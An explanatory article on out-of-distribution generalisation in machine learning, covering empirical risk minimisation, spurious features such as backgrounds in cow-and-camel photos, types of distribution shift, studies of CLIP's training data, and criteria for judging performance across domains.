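# Out-of-distribution generalisation in machine learning: what it is, and why learners in changing environments need it

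## Learning from a fixed distribution

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning system to perform well on data whose statistics differ from those of its training data. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2019) gives the example of a translation program trained on United Nations documents. The program generalises in distribution when it translates more United Nations documents, and out of distribution when it translates requests from ordinary users, which are written in colloquial language with longer or shorter sentences. Classical machine-learning theory deals with the in-distribution case, and its main guarantee depends on the statistics staying the same.

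### Examples, loss and risk

In supervised learning, a learner receives examples, each of which pairs an input with a label. In a wildlife survey, the input might be a photo and the label the name of the animal in it. The learner uses these examples to produce a predictor, a function *f* that takes any input *x* and returns a guess *f(x)* at its label. A predictor whose labels are categories is also called a classifier. A loss function ℓ measures how bad each guess is. The simplest loss for classification is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For numerical labels, a common choice is the squared difference between the guess and the true label.

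The theory treats examples as random draws from a probability distribution *P* over pairs of inputs and labels. *P* determines how often each kind of input occurs and how likely each label is given the input. The input need not determine the label, so even the best learner can make errors. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives the example of guessing a person's sex from their height: if 60% of people who are 1.70 metres tall are men, the best guess at that height is wrong 40% of the time.

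The risk of a predictor is its average loss over the distribution:

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,\big[\,\ell(f(X),\,Y)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs (*X*, *Y*) drawn from *P*. With the zero-or-one loss, the risk is the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh example. The subscript *P* matters because a predictor has a risk only relative to a stated distribution, and the same *f* can have a low risk under one distribution and a high risk under another.

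Since the learner does not know *P*, it cannot compute the risk. What it can compute is the average loss on its *n* training examples, the empirical risk:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i),\,y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing, from a given set of predictors, the one with the lowest empirical risk. Vapnik (1991), in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, set this out as a general principle and noted that older methods such as least squares are instances of it. He also reported that a five-layer neural network, trained by ERM to read handwritten and printed digits from the US Postal database, misread 5.1% of the digits in a separate test set, compared with roughly 2.5% for people.

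### One distribution for past and future

Low loss on old examples is a reason to expect low loss on new ones only if the new ones resemble the old. Classical theory ensures this by assuming that all examples, in training and afterwards, are independent draws from the same distribution *P* (usually abbreviated i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"). It makes no other assumptions, so *P* can have any shape and the learner need not know anything about it.

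Independence and sameness can fail separately. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf regard independent sampling as a safe assumption for digits written by many people. It is a poor assumption in drug discovery, because testing compounds is expensive and chemists hand-pick the few they test, so these do not represent the rest. Sameness means that *P* does not change over time. It fails when measurements come from a changing process, or when someone trains a classifier in one place and uses it in another.

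People disagree about how often the assumption is reasonable. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, 2026) cites the statistician Peter Grünwald, who thinks it may be quite realistic in some situations, and Glenn Shafer, who is more sceptical. Sterkenburg adds that even if the assumption holds while the learner is learning, a later change in the data undermines the definition of the "true risk" that the learner was supposed to minimise, because there is no longer a single *P* to define it by.

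### What the classical guarantee covers

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave an early and influential form of the guarantee. He called a class of concepts learnable if some algorithm, given random examples, finds in a feasible number of steps a rule that is very probably almost right. A rule is almost right if the cases it gets wrong have a low total probability under the distribution that supplied the examples.

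*Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) extended the idea to geometric concepts. In one example, a man has "medium build" if he weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and stands between 5'4" and 6'0", so the concept is a rectangle on a chart of weight against height. The learner does not know the rectangle's edges. It receives the weights and heights of randomly chosen men, along with whether each has medium build, and draws the tightest rectangle that contains all the men of medium build in the sample.

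This learned rectangle always lies inside the true one, so it misclassifies only the men in the gap between the two. We can bound the gap using four strips along the inner edges of the true rectangle, each just wide enough to hold a share ε/4 of the population. If the sample includes at least one man from every strip, the learned rectangle reaches into all four, and the men it misses make up less than a share ε of the population. A sample of *m* men leaves a given strip empty with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon/4)^m$, which shrinks quickly as *m* grows. A sample of $(4/\varepsilon)\ln(4/\delta)$ men is therefore enough to bring the error down to ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence, that is 351 men.

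Blumer and colleagues proved that, apart from trivial cases, a guarantee of this kind exists exactly when the class of rules has a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. This dimension is a measure of the class's flexibility, defined as the largest number of points to which rules in the class can assign every possible combination of labels. Sterkenburg explains that if the dimension is finite, then given enough examples, ERM very probably selects a rule whose risk is close to the lowest in the class, even when no rule in the class is perfect. The selected rule's training error is also very probably close to its risk, so a user who picked a poor class of rules can expect to notice this from the training error.

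Theorists call these results "distribution-free" because the guarantee holds for any distribution *P*, provided that both the training examples and the later cases come from *P*. In the rectangle example, the men in the gap are rare in the population that the sample came from, which is all the proof requires. If the rule is then applied to a population made up entirely of such men, it is wrong about every one of them, despite the 351 training examples.

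Valiant openly accepted this restriction. He wrote that the teacher and learner need to agree only on the overwhelming majority of "natural inputs", and that how their rules behave on unnatural inputs is irrelevant. This is reasonable as long as the inputs that count as natural don't change.

The training distribution is the distribution that the learner's examples came from. The deployment distribution is the distribution of the data the learner encounters in use, and in experiments it is called the test distribution. Any difference between the training and deployment distributions is a shift, whether it affects the inputs, the labels or the relationship between them. Data are out of distribution if they come from a distribution other than the training distribution. The classical guarantee bounds the risk only under the training distribution.

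### Shape and background

In an invented example, a classifier has to tell cows from camels in photos and can rely on either of two cues. The animal's shape points to the correct label in 85% of photos, regardless of location. In the other 15%, the animal is blurred, distant or half hidden. The background (grass for cows, sand for camels) points to the correct label in 95% of the training photos. The deployment photos come from places where cows wander onto beaches and camels graze in green fields, so the background points to the correct label in only 10% of them.

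| Rule | Error under the training distribution | Error under the deployment distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Go by shape | 15% | 15% |
| Go by background | 5% | 90% |

ERM is very likely to select the background rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a standard bound for a finite set of rules. With two rules and 1,000 training photos, both training errors lie within 4.7 percentage points of the corresponding risks, with probability at least 95%. The background rule's training error is then at most 9.7% and the shape rule's at least 10.3%, so ERM selects the background rule. Ten thousand photos of the same kind would narrow the margin to about 1.5 points and make ERM even more likely to choose the wrong rule for deployment.

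Letting the classifier combine both cues may not help either. Suppose cows and camels are equally common and the two cues fail independently. The cues then disagree in 18.5% of the training photos, and the background is right in 77% of those cases. The best combined rule under the training distribution therefore always follows the background.

ERM has worked correctly here. Its guarantee covers only risk under the training distribution, where the background rule does have the lower risk. As Arjovsky remarks, ERM was never meant for out-of-distribution generalisation. Checking the classifier on photos held back from the training collection would not expose the problem, because those photos have the same backgrounds in the same proportions. The background is a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in training but whose link to the label can change. A learner cannot tell which of the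 two cues is spurious from the error rates on the training photos alone, so it needs some further assumption.

The failure in Arjovsky's thought experiment about cows and camels also occurs with real photographs. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows a commercial image-recognition service that correctly labels a cow on an alpine pasture but misses cows on a beach. The main experiment used camera traps, which take a picture when an animal moves past. The researchers trained a classifier on pictures from ten places in the American Southwest and tested it on new pictures from the same places and from nine others in the region. The error rate was 19.06% at the familiar places and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. Errors still more than doubled at the new places, so the scenery outside the crop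 cannot be the whole explanation. The distribution of pictures from a fixed camera also shifts over time, because vegetation and the mix of species change with the seasons. Splitting the pictures at a single date therefore made the task harder, and the researchers avoided this effect by taking training and test pictures from alternate days.

Waterbirds, a benchmark of water birds and land birds pasted onto pictures of water and land, is a closer match to the invented numbers. Background and label agree in 4,555 of its 4,795 training images, or 95%. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained an image network on it by ERM. The network classified 93.6% of test images correctly overall, but only 74.9% in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. That is a much milder failure than 90% error, presumably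 because a real network uses both cues at once. Without the 240 training images in which background and label disagree, accuracy fell to 68.4% overall and 33.4% in the worst combination.

Practitioners still take this problem into account. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) presents an open model for recognising British mammals and warns that the model's strong scores do not show that it will work at a new site, with a new camera or in another season. According to the paper, models of this type tend to learn about the cameras as much as about the animals.

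### Learners that act

In the standard set-up, a classifier's guess has no effect on which photo arrives next. In reinforcement learning, the learner's choices can affect what it sees next. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the decision-maker the agent and everything else the environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, which usually shows only part of the environment's state, and chooses an action. The environment responds with a new observation and a reward, a number that defines the agent's goal. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same cycle and adds that one observation may be too little to act on, so an agent may do better to use its whole history of observations, actions and rewards. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. A good policy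 yields a high total reward on average, just as a good predictor has low risk. For instance, a robot that surveys animals in a nature reserve might observe through a camera, act by driving somewhere, and earn a point for each animal it identifies correctly.

If the robot's policy takes it to waterholes, most of its photos will show waterholes, and if the policy changes, so will the photos. A single fixed *P* is no longer the obvious starting point for such a learner. It is also easy to confuse the question of what counts as success on changed data with the question of why the data changed. The first requires a definition. We have to decide whether the shape rule generalises because its error stays at 15%, because it beats the background rule in deployment, or because it would perform well across a range of possible deployments. The second is a factual question about the agent and its surroundings,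 since the causes of change include the agent's actions, its ageing sensors and other agents. The same definition of success applies whether the robot drove to the beach itself or somebody moved the cows there.

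## What makes data out of distribution

Photos of cows on beaches are out of distribution for a classifier trained on alpine pastures, and in distribution for one trained on beach photos, although the photos are the same. Being out of distribution (OOD) is a relation between two distributions. Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, write it as an inequality between the joint distributions of inputs and labels:

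$$P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{test}}(X,Y)$$

Any difference satisfies this condition, from a slightly brighter lens to a different continent. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise the definition and warn that researchers may mistake progress in limited cases for progress on OOD data in general. They propose four narrower types: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. An older and more common approach is to specify which part of the joint distribution changed.

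### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

The joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

*P(x)* is how often each input occurs, and *P(y|x)* is how likely each label is given the input. *P(y)* is how common each label is, and *P(x|y)* is how the inputs with a given label are distributed.

A hypothetical clinic uses fever to predict whether a patient has flu. In its training records, 10% of patients have flu. Fever occurs in 90% of patients with flu and 10% of those without it.

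- **Covariate shift:** *P(x)* changes and *P(y|x)* stays the same. The clinic starts sending half of the patients without a fever to a pharmacist. Fevers become more common among the patients who remain, but a fever is as strong a sign of flu as before.
- **Label shift:** *P(y)* changes and *P(x|y)* stays the same. An epidemic raises the share of patients with flu to 50%, and the symptoms do not change.
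- **Concept shift:** *P(y|x)* changes. The clinic starts checking diagnoses in a laboratory, which rejects a third of the flu diagnoses among feverish patients. The same people arrive with the same fevers, but fewer of them get the label "flu".

| | Patients with a fever | Flu among the feverish | Patients with flu | Fever among those with flu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | 18% | 50% | 10% | 90% |
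| Covariate shift | 31% | 50% | 16% | 95% |
| Label shift | 50% | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| Concept shift | 18% | 33% | 7% | 86% |

The epidemic also changes *P(y|x)*, since the chance that a feverish patient has flu rises from 50% to 90%. The definitions of label shift and concept shift therefore overlap unless concept shift excludes changes that come purely from label frequencies. The literature uses these terms loosely. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic shift" for any change in *P(y|x)* and has no separate category for label shift. It also uses the term for new classes, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of a fox. It is clearer to treat new classes separately, because recalibration cannot help a classifier that has no label for foxes.

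The kind of shift also depends on what counts as the input. If a whole photo is enough to determine which animal it shows, moving cows to beaches is a covariate shift, because some photos become more common but each keeps its label. For a classifier that receives only the background, the same move is a concept shift, because sand used to appear with camels and now appears with cows.

Covariate shift can cause errors even though the best answer for each input stays the same, because a learner with limited data rarely finds the best answer for every input. The tight rectangle for "medium build", for example, fails under covariate shift alone when the new population comes from the gap at its edges.

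### Familiar inputs and inputs outside the support

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that it can produce. If every deployment input lies in the support of the training distribution, a covariate shift only reweights familiar inputs. Give each input the weight $w(x) = P_{\text{deploy}}(x)/P_{\text{train}}(x)$, and write *r(x)* for the predictor's average loss on input *x*. Then

$$R_{\text{deploy}}(f) = \sum_x P_{\text{deploy}}(x)\,r(x) = \sum_x P_{\text{train}}(x)\,w(x)\,r(x)$$

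The sum on the right is an average over the training distribution, so old examples are enough to estimate the new risk if we know the weights. When the clinic sends patients to the pharmacist, each old record of a patient with a fever gets a weight of about 1.7, and every other record gets about 0.85.

Outside the support of the training distribution, $P_{\text{train}}(x)$ is zero, so the importance weight, which divides by it, is undefined. The training examples include no such inputs, so reweighting their losses cannot estimate the loss there. A predictor's performance on these inputs depends on how the learner extrapolates, which requires assumptions beyond the data.

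With a finite sample, the boundary is less sharp. A kind of photo that makes up one in a billion of the training distribution is inside the support, but a million training photos have only about a 0.1% chance of including one. Large weights cause a milder form of this problem. In Waterbirds, background and label disagree in 240 training images. If they disagreed in half of the deployment images, each of those 240 would get a weight of ten, and together they would carry half the weight in the risk estimate.

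Familiar features that are paired with labels in new ways can be harder for a learner than inputs outside the support. Hu and colleagues describe photos of cats and dogs in a cage, at home, on grass and on snow. Training photos might cover only some of these backgrounds, or they might cover all four but show every cat in a cage or at home and every dog on grass or snow. They tested both situations with photos of faces, where the label was gender and the irrelevant feature was hair colour. The average accuracy of six networks was 97.85% in distribution and 87.81% on hair colours that were absent from training. When the hair colours were familiar but were paired with gender differently in the test, average accuracy fell from 99.13% to 28.34%.

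### One input on its own

A single photo does not have a distribution that can be compared with another, as a collection of photos does. A man who is 2.05 metres tall could come from the general population or from a basketball league. His height is evidence about which, but does not settle it. A single input can rule out a distribution by itself only if it lies outside that distribution's support, the set of values the distribution can produce.

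Low probability can be a very poor test of whether data is out of distribution. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, yet anyone who saw it would conclude that someone had swapped the coin. Normal sequences contain about 600 heads. Each is far less probable than the all-heads sequence, but there are so many that together they account for nearly all the probability. The same thing can happen with images, which have many thousands of dimensions.

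Whether an input is OOD also depends on the representation, meaning the features used to compare it with the training data. A cow on a beach is unusual if the features are the animal and its surroundings, but not if they are brightness and colour. Many OOD detection methods use the features or the uncertainty of a classifier trained for another purpose. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that this cannot work in general. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns features that distinguish the two, and it may confidently classify something else as a cat or a dog.

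### A pixel, a long sum and a convex hull

Suppose a fault in a new camera turns the top-left pixel of every photo pure white, and that this pixel was never pure white in training. Every deployment photo is then outside the training support, and the two distributions are as far apart as possible by the usual measures, because the pixel alone distinguishes them without error. Yet a predictor that ignores the pixel has exactly the same risk as before. The photos are correctly classed as OOD, but this does not indicate how difficult they are for a predictor. The same fault could be ruinous if one camera with a white pixel had taken all the camel photos in the training set, because the pixel would then be a spurious feature. Whether ignoring an irrelevant pixel counts as generalising depends on the criterion of success.

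Sequences longer than any in training are a more serious case. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, considers networks trained on sequences of up to 16 digits. A sequence of 100 digits lies completely outside the training support, and Wei describes how accuracy on sums can drop abruptly from near-perfect to the level of guessing. Wei also built a network that applies one learned rule to each small neighbourhood of digits, repeatedly, until the result settles. After training on 16-digit sums, it added million-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. This may be possible because each column in an addition involves only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. That makes 200 cases, and a modest collection of 16-digit sums contains them all, so every column of a million-digit sum is within the training support even though the whole sequence is not.

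A geometric argument seems to threaten the distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. The convex hull of a set of points is the region that a tight skin stretched around them would enclose. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, call a prediction interpolation if the new input lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, and extrapolation otherwise. They cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in *d* dimensions. As *d* grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull unless there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ training points, which is 11 trillion for 100 dimensions. They found a similar pattern in real pictures. They took the 512 numbers with which a trained network represents each ImageNet picture and kept a random few of them. With 10 numbers, 90% of test pictures lay inside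 the hull of a million training pictures. With 20 numbers, 26% did, and with 30, 1% did.

A test point can lie outside the hull of the training data and still be in distribution. Otherwise, nearly all test data would be OOD. In the theorem, the new point is drawn from the same distribution as the training points. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also notes that generalising in high dimensions requires extrapolation even when nothing has shifted. The hull depends only on the finite training sample, so it can differ from the support of the underlying distribution. An input can also be inside the hull and outside the support. For example, the pixel-by-pixel average of a cow photo and a camel photo in the training set lies on the line between them, and so inside the hull, but no ordinary camera trap produces such an image.

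Whether test data lie inside the convex hull of the training data depends on the representation. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compressed the last hidden layer of small image classifiers from 128 numbers to between four and eight, with almost no loss of accuracy. In the compressed space, most test pictures lay inside the hull. But being inside it had no obvious relationship to accuracy, and closeness to individual training pictures predicted accuracy better. The convex hull is therefore a poor test of whether data are OOD or difficult to classify.

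### Sketches in CLIP's training data

All these cases assume that we know the training distribution, but for models trained on much of the web, usually nobody does. The best-studied example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with their captions. It classifies a picture by comparing it with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog".

Researchers often test such models on sets designed around ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled pictures, nearly all of them photos. ImageNet-Sketch has sketches of the same kinds of object, and ImageNet-R has other renditions, such as paintings. These sets are OOD relative to ImageNet. CLIP does far better on them than models trained on ImageNet, which looked like strong OOD generalisation. But CLIP's training images came from the web, which is full of sketches, so these sets may not be OOD for CLIP.

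In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first tested whether near-duplicates of test images in the training data explained CLIP's advantage. They combined LAION-200M, a set of about 200 million captioned web images, with ImageNet. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet picture and deleted every LAION image that was more similar, so that the remaining data was no closer to the test images than ImageNet itself. They then trained CLIP from scratch. Deleting 8.3 million images lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.21% to 44.78%, and deleting 5.7 million for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.48%. A model trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photos, would be expected to reach only about 14% on the sketches, so near-duplicates explained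 a small part of CLIP's advantage.

That experiment dealt with sample contamination, where the training set contains test images or close copies of them. It did not remove domain contamination, where the training set contains other examples from the test domain. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as sketches. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure removed similar sketches of dogs but kept sketches of other things. The researchers acknowledged this and made no claim about CLIP's true OOD performance. They doubted that anyone could draw a fair boundary around "sketches", and asked whether tattoos or small drawings on objects in photos would count.

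Several of the same researchers later drew a boundary anyway. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) sorts images by texture. Images that keep fine-grained texture are natural, those with flat or simplified texture are renditions, and mixtures are ambiguous. One person labelled 19,000 LAION images. Two others relabelled 3,000 of them, and the majority label matched the original 93% of the time. The team then trained classifiers on the labels to sort the whole collection, setting them strictly enough that 98% of the images they accepted in validation were correct. By this count, at least 7.90% of LAION-200M, or about 16 million images, are renditions, compared with at least 0.40% of ImageNet. The dataset from the earlier study, which excluded images similar to six test sets, still contained at least 6.40% renditions.

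The researchers then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only. For comparison, they trained it on 57 million images drawn at random from LAION-200M, and on versions of the natural set in which renditions replaced 13 or 16 million images. They also removed misplaced pictures from the test sets, since some of the supposed renditions were ordinary photos. The table gives accuracy on the cleaned tests, averaged over five sets of natural images and seven of renditions.

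| Training images (57 million in each case) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions was less than half of what the random sample gave. On the original test sets, it was 21.98%, compared with 40.66% for the random sample. The relative gap was about as wide for training sets as small as 4 million images, so there is no sign that more photos would close it. The random sample also differs from the natural set by including many ambiguous images, so the rows with replacements are better evidence. Swapping in 13 million renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. The team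 did not control which objects appeared in each domain, so some of the gain could come from a different mix of objects.

The two experiments are consistent because they compare the test sketches with different training distributions. Deleting near-duplicates made the particular test sketches new to CLIP, but sketches in general were still well inside the training support. Removing renditions took out the whole style, except for images missed through sorting errors. CLIP can recognise a new sketch without having seen a copy of it, but it relies heavily on having learned from other sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues call the apparent OOD generalisation of web-trained models an illusion. That is a little strong, since an accuracy of 17.81% is far above chance with hundreds of classes, and they themselves conclude that CLIP generalises slightly.

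Smaller experiments show cases between these extremes. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested CLIP models on sketches of a fixed group of objects. Training on natural images alone gave 19.5% accuracy. Adding clip art, paintings and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. Also adding sketches of the tested objects raised it to 44.3%. Variety therefore helps with a style the model has never seen, but it does not replace examples of that style.

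Training on sketches of other objects helped only when those objects were not possible answers in the test. When they were possible answers, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly worse than with no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to treat every sketch as one of the objects it had seen sketched. When they were not possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%. This supports the explanation of the near-duplicate result, because a model can learn a good deal about sketches from sketches of other objects.

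### Deciding what is OOD for a language model

Filtering 200 million images and retraining CLIP is expensive but feasible. Doing the same for a large language model is usually infeasible, and the developers of most leading models do not publish their training data. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that training on such broad collections has blurred the boundary between in-distribution and OOD data. Recent work addresses this problem by building a small world with a known boundary, by measuring inside the model how unfamiliar an input is, or by choosing test items that are likely to be unfamiliar.

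Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, do the first two. They trained a small language model, one character at a time, on simple stories that GPT-4 had written and that should contain no typing errors. For this model, misspelled words are OOD by construction. They also trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large stock. When every word had a typo, the model's activity involved nearly 30% more of these features than it did for clean text. The researchers combine two signs of unfamiliarity into an "energy score":

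$$F = \frac{\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here *a* is the model's internal activity and *â* is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The first term is the reconstruction error, divided by its median *s* on the autoencoder's training data. In the second term, $z_i$ is the strength of feature *i* and $p_i$ is how often that feature was active in that data. A feature active half the time adds nothing, while one active 1% of the time adds 4.6 times its strength.

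The score can indicate whether a single input is out of distribution, but only relative to the autoencoder's training data and at one layer of the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the autoencoder was trained on a million chatbot conversations rather than on Llama's own training data. A high score means that a prompt is unlike those conversations in Llama's internal representation.

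Typos did harm larger models. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 66.7% to 51.01% when 5% of the words in the questions contained errors. The accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, fell from 91.26% to 86.45%, although most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the errors. Suresh and colleagues treat these questions as OOD, but misspelled text is surely inside the support for models trained on the web, so this looks more like a reweighting towards inputs that are rarer in training.

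For models that take both images and text, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, reject the older practice of testing on classes missing from training, because nobody can list the classes in web data. They call an object in a picture OOD if it has little to do with the main scene or looks unusual. To find such objects, they use CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to score how well each picture matches the name of an object in it. A model marks the pair as OOD if the score is low or another name scores higher. The hard part of the benchmark contains only the pairs that both models marked. GPT-4o answered 91.95% of questions correctly on in-distribution pairs and 65.13% on the hard ones. All ten models tested did worse on the hard pairs, though none is among the strongest of late 2026.

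For open models, Lin and colleagues also estimate how much the training data overlap with pairs selected in the same way, and report that the overlap is negligible. They don't have the training data for closed models, so they take the drop in accuracy as the evidence that the pairs are OOD. This is close to circular, because we would also expect accuracy to drop on difficult data that are in distribution. The selection picks out objects that are hard for two image models to match, and small, half-hidden or oddly shaped objects would be hard for most models however often they had occurred in training.

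## What counts as generalising under a shift

When there is a single known deployment, the rule that tells cows from camels by shape (15% error) clearly generalises better than the rule that uses the background (90% error). When there are several possible deployments, which rule generalises better depends on the criterion, and researchers use at least five.

### Five criteria

The most direct criterion is the ordinary risk under one named target distribution, $R_{\text{target}}(f)$.

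Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, define the problem as finding the model with the lowest risk under the test distribution. This criterion suits a developer who knows where the predictor will be used, such as a particular hospital, and can get labelled examples from there to measure the risk, but a low risk at that hospital does not guarantee a low risk at another.

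A second criterion is the gap between target risk and training risk:

$$\text{gap}(f) = R_{\text{target}}(f) - R_{\text{train}}(f)$$

Arjovsky introduces generalisation as keeping such a gap small. The gap is a useful diagnostic because it separates errors caused by the shift from errors the predictor was already making. But it is a poor goal, because a classifier that tosses a coin is wrong half the time everywhere and so has no gap. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, make the same objection to a related condition, that a model's predictions should have the same relation to the labels in every domain, since random guesses satisfy it. Whether the gap shrinks can also depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the camera-trap experiment by Beery and colleagues, cropping the pictures cut the difference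 in error rates between familiar and new places from 22 to 11 percentage points, but the ratio of the two rates rose from 2.2 to 2.4.

Often nobody can name the target in advance, but people can describe a set $\mathcal{E}$ of domains that it might be. Write $R_e(f)$ for the risk in domain *e*. The worst-case criterion is then

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f) = \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}} R_e(f)$$

Arjovsky mostly uses the worst-case criterion. It requires a description of the possible domains but no estimate of how likely each is. Its main weakness is that it scores a predictor only on the hardest domain. If one camera is so blurred that every predictor fails on it equally, the criterion cannot distinguish a predictor that does well on the other cameras from one that does badly.

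The average criterion requires a probability distribution *Q* over the domains:

$$R_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{e\sim Q}\big[R_e(f)\big]$$

The earliest work on domain generalisation, in which a learner trains on several domains and is tested on unseen ones, used this criterion. Arjovsky doubts that people can often express what they know about future domains as a distribution, and adds that even if they could, the calculations would often be intractable.

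Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, consider the average too lax and the worst case too cautious. They choose a probability α and look for the lowest level of risk that the predictor stays within in at least a share α of domains:

$$R_{\alpha}(f) = \min\big\{t : \Pr_{e\sim Q}\big[R_e(f)\le t\big]\ge \alpha\big\}$$

Setting α to 0.5 gives the median domain, and setting it to 1 gives the worst case, apart from domains that have no probability under *Q*. Financial analysts call this quantity "value at risk" when they apply it to portfolio losses. The learner doesn't need to know *Q*, but the training domains must be independent draws from it.

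### Three domains, two winners

Suppose the cow-and-camel classifier may be deployed in any of three domains. The background agrees with the label in 95% of photos in the first domain, 50% in the second and 10% in the third. The training photos come from the first domain, which accounts for 90% of deployments. The other two account for 5% each.

| Criterion | Background rule | Shape rule | Coin toss |
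|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in the first domain | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| Risk in the third domain | 90% | 15% | 50% |
| Gap between the third domain and training | 85 points | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 11.5% | 15% | 50% |
| Quantile, α = 0.90 | 5% | 15% | 50% |
| Quantile, α = 0.95 | 50% | 15% | 50% |
| Worst case | 90% | 15% | 50% |

The background rule has the lower average error, at 0.90 × 5% + 0.05 × 50% + 0.05 × 90% = 11.5%. The shape rule's worst-case error is 75 percentage points lower. Under the quantile criterion, the background rule is better up to α = 0.90 and the shape rule is better above that. Under the worst-case criterion, tossing a coin also beats the background rule, but few users would accept that ranking if nine in ten deployments are in the first domain.

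The average criterion depends on getting the weights right. If the two rarer domains stay equally likely, the background rule does better on average only while the first domain has more than about 85% of the weight. In one sense, the average criterion is also not about OOD generalisation at all. Drawing a domain from *Q* and then a photo from that domain is the same as drawing a photo from one mixed distribution, so the average risk is the ordinary risk under that mixture. *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning* (Singh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument by the statistician Peter Walley that assuming a distribution over distributions brings back the i.i.d. assumption. Arjovsky accepts the practical consequence that ERM is essentially the best available method if the training domains are draws from the same *Q* as later ones, and the user cares about the average and knows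 nothing else about the data.

The criteria can also rank methods differently on real data. Eastwood and colleagues compared ERM with minimising a high quantile of risk across domains (α = 0.99) on OGB-MolPCBA, a molecule-classification benchmark with 43,793 test domains. ERM had the lower mean risk, 0.051 against 0.053, but the higher risk in the worst domain, 16.04 against 7.16. Domains contain 3.6 molecules on average, so the worst-case figures may reflect a few unusual molecules. On pictures from 48 unseen camera traps, training with α = 0.99 did better than ERM on both measures, lowering the mean risk from 1.31 to 0.99 and the worst-domain risk from 5.25 to 3.55.

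A predictor's worst-case error depends on which domains are in the set. ColoredMNIST is a benchmark of handwritten digits in which the learner classifies each digit as low (0–4) or high (5–9). The digit's shape indicates the right class 75% of the time. Its colour indicates the right class 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. Over the training domains alone, a predictor that uses colour has a lower worst-case error (20%) than one that uses shape (25%). Adding the test domain raises the colour predictor's worst-case error to 90%. Eastwood and colleagues found that GroupDRO, a method that minimises the worst risk over the training domains, reached an accuracy of 29.0% in the test domain, compared with 27.9% for ERM.

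A benchmark tends to test one of the two criteria. According to Yu and colleagues, datasets with a small minority group, such as Waterbirds, mainly measure worst-group performance, while datasets for domain generalisation mainly measure average performance. A method can therefore do well on one kind of benchmark and be mediocre on the other.

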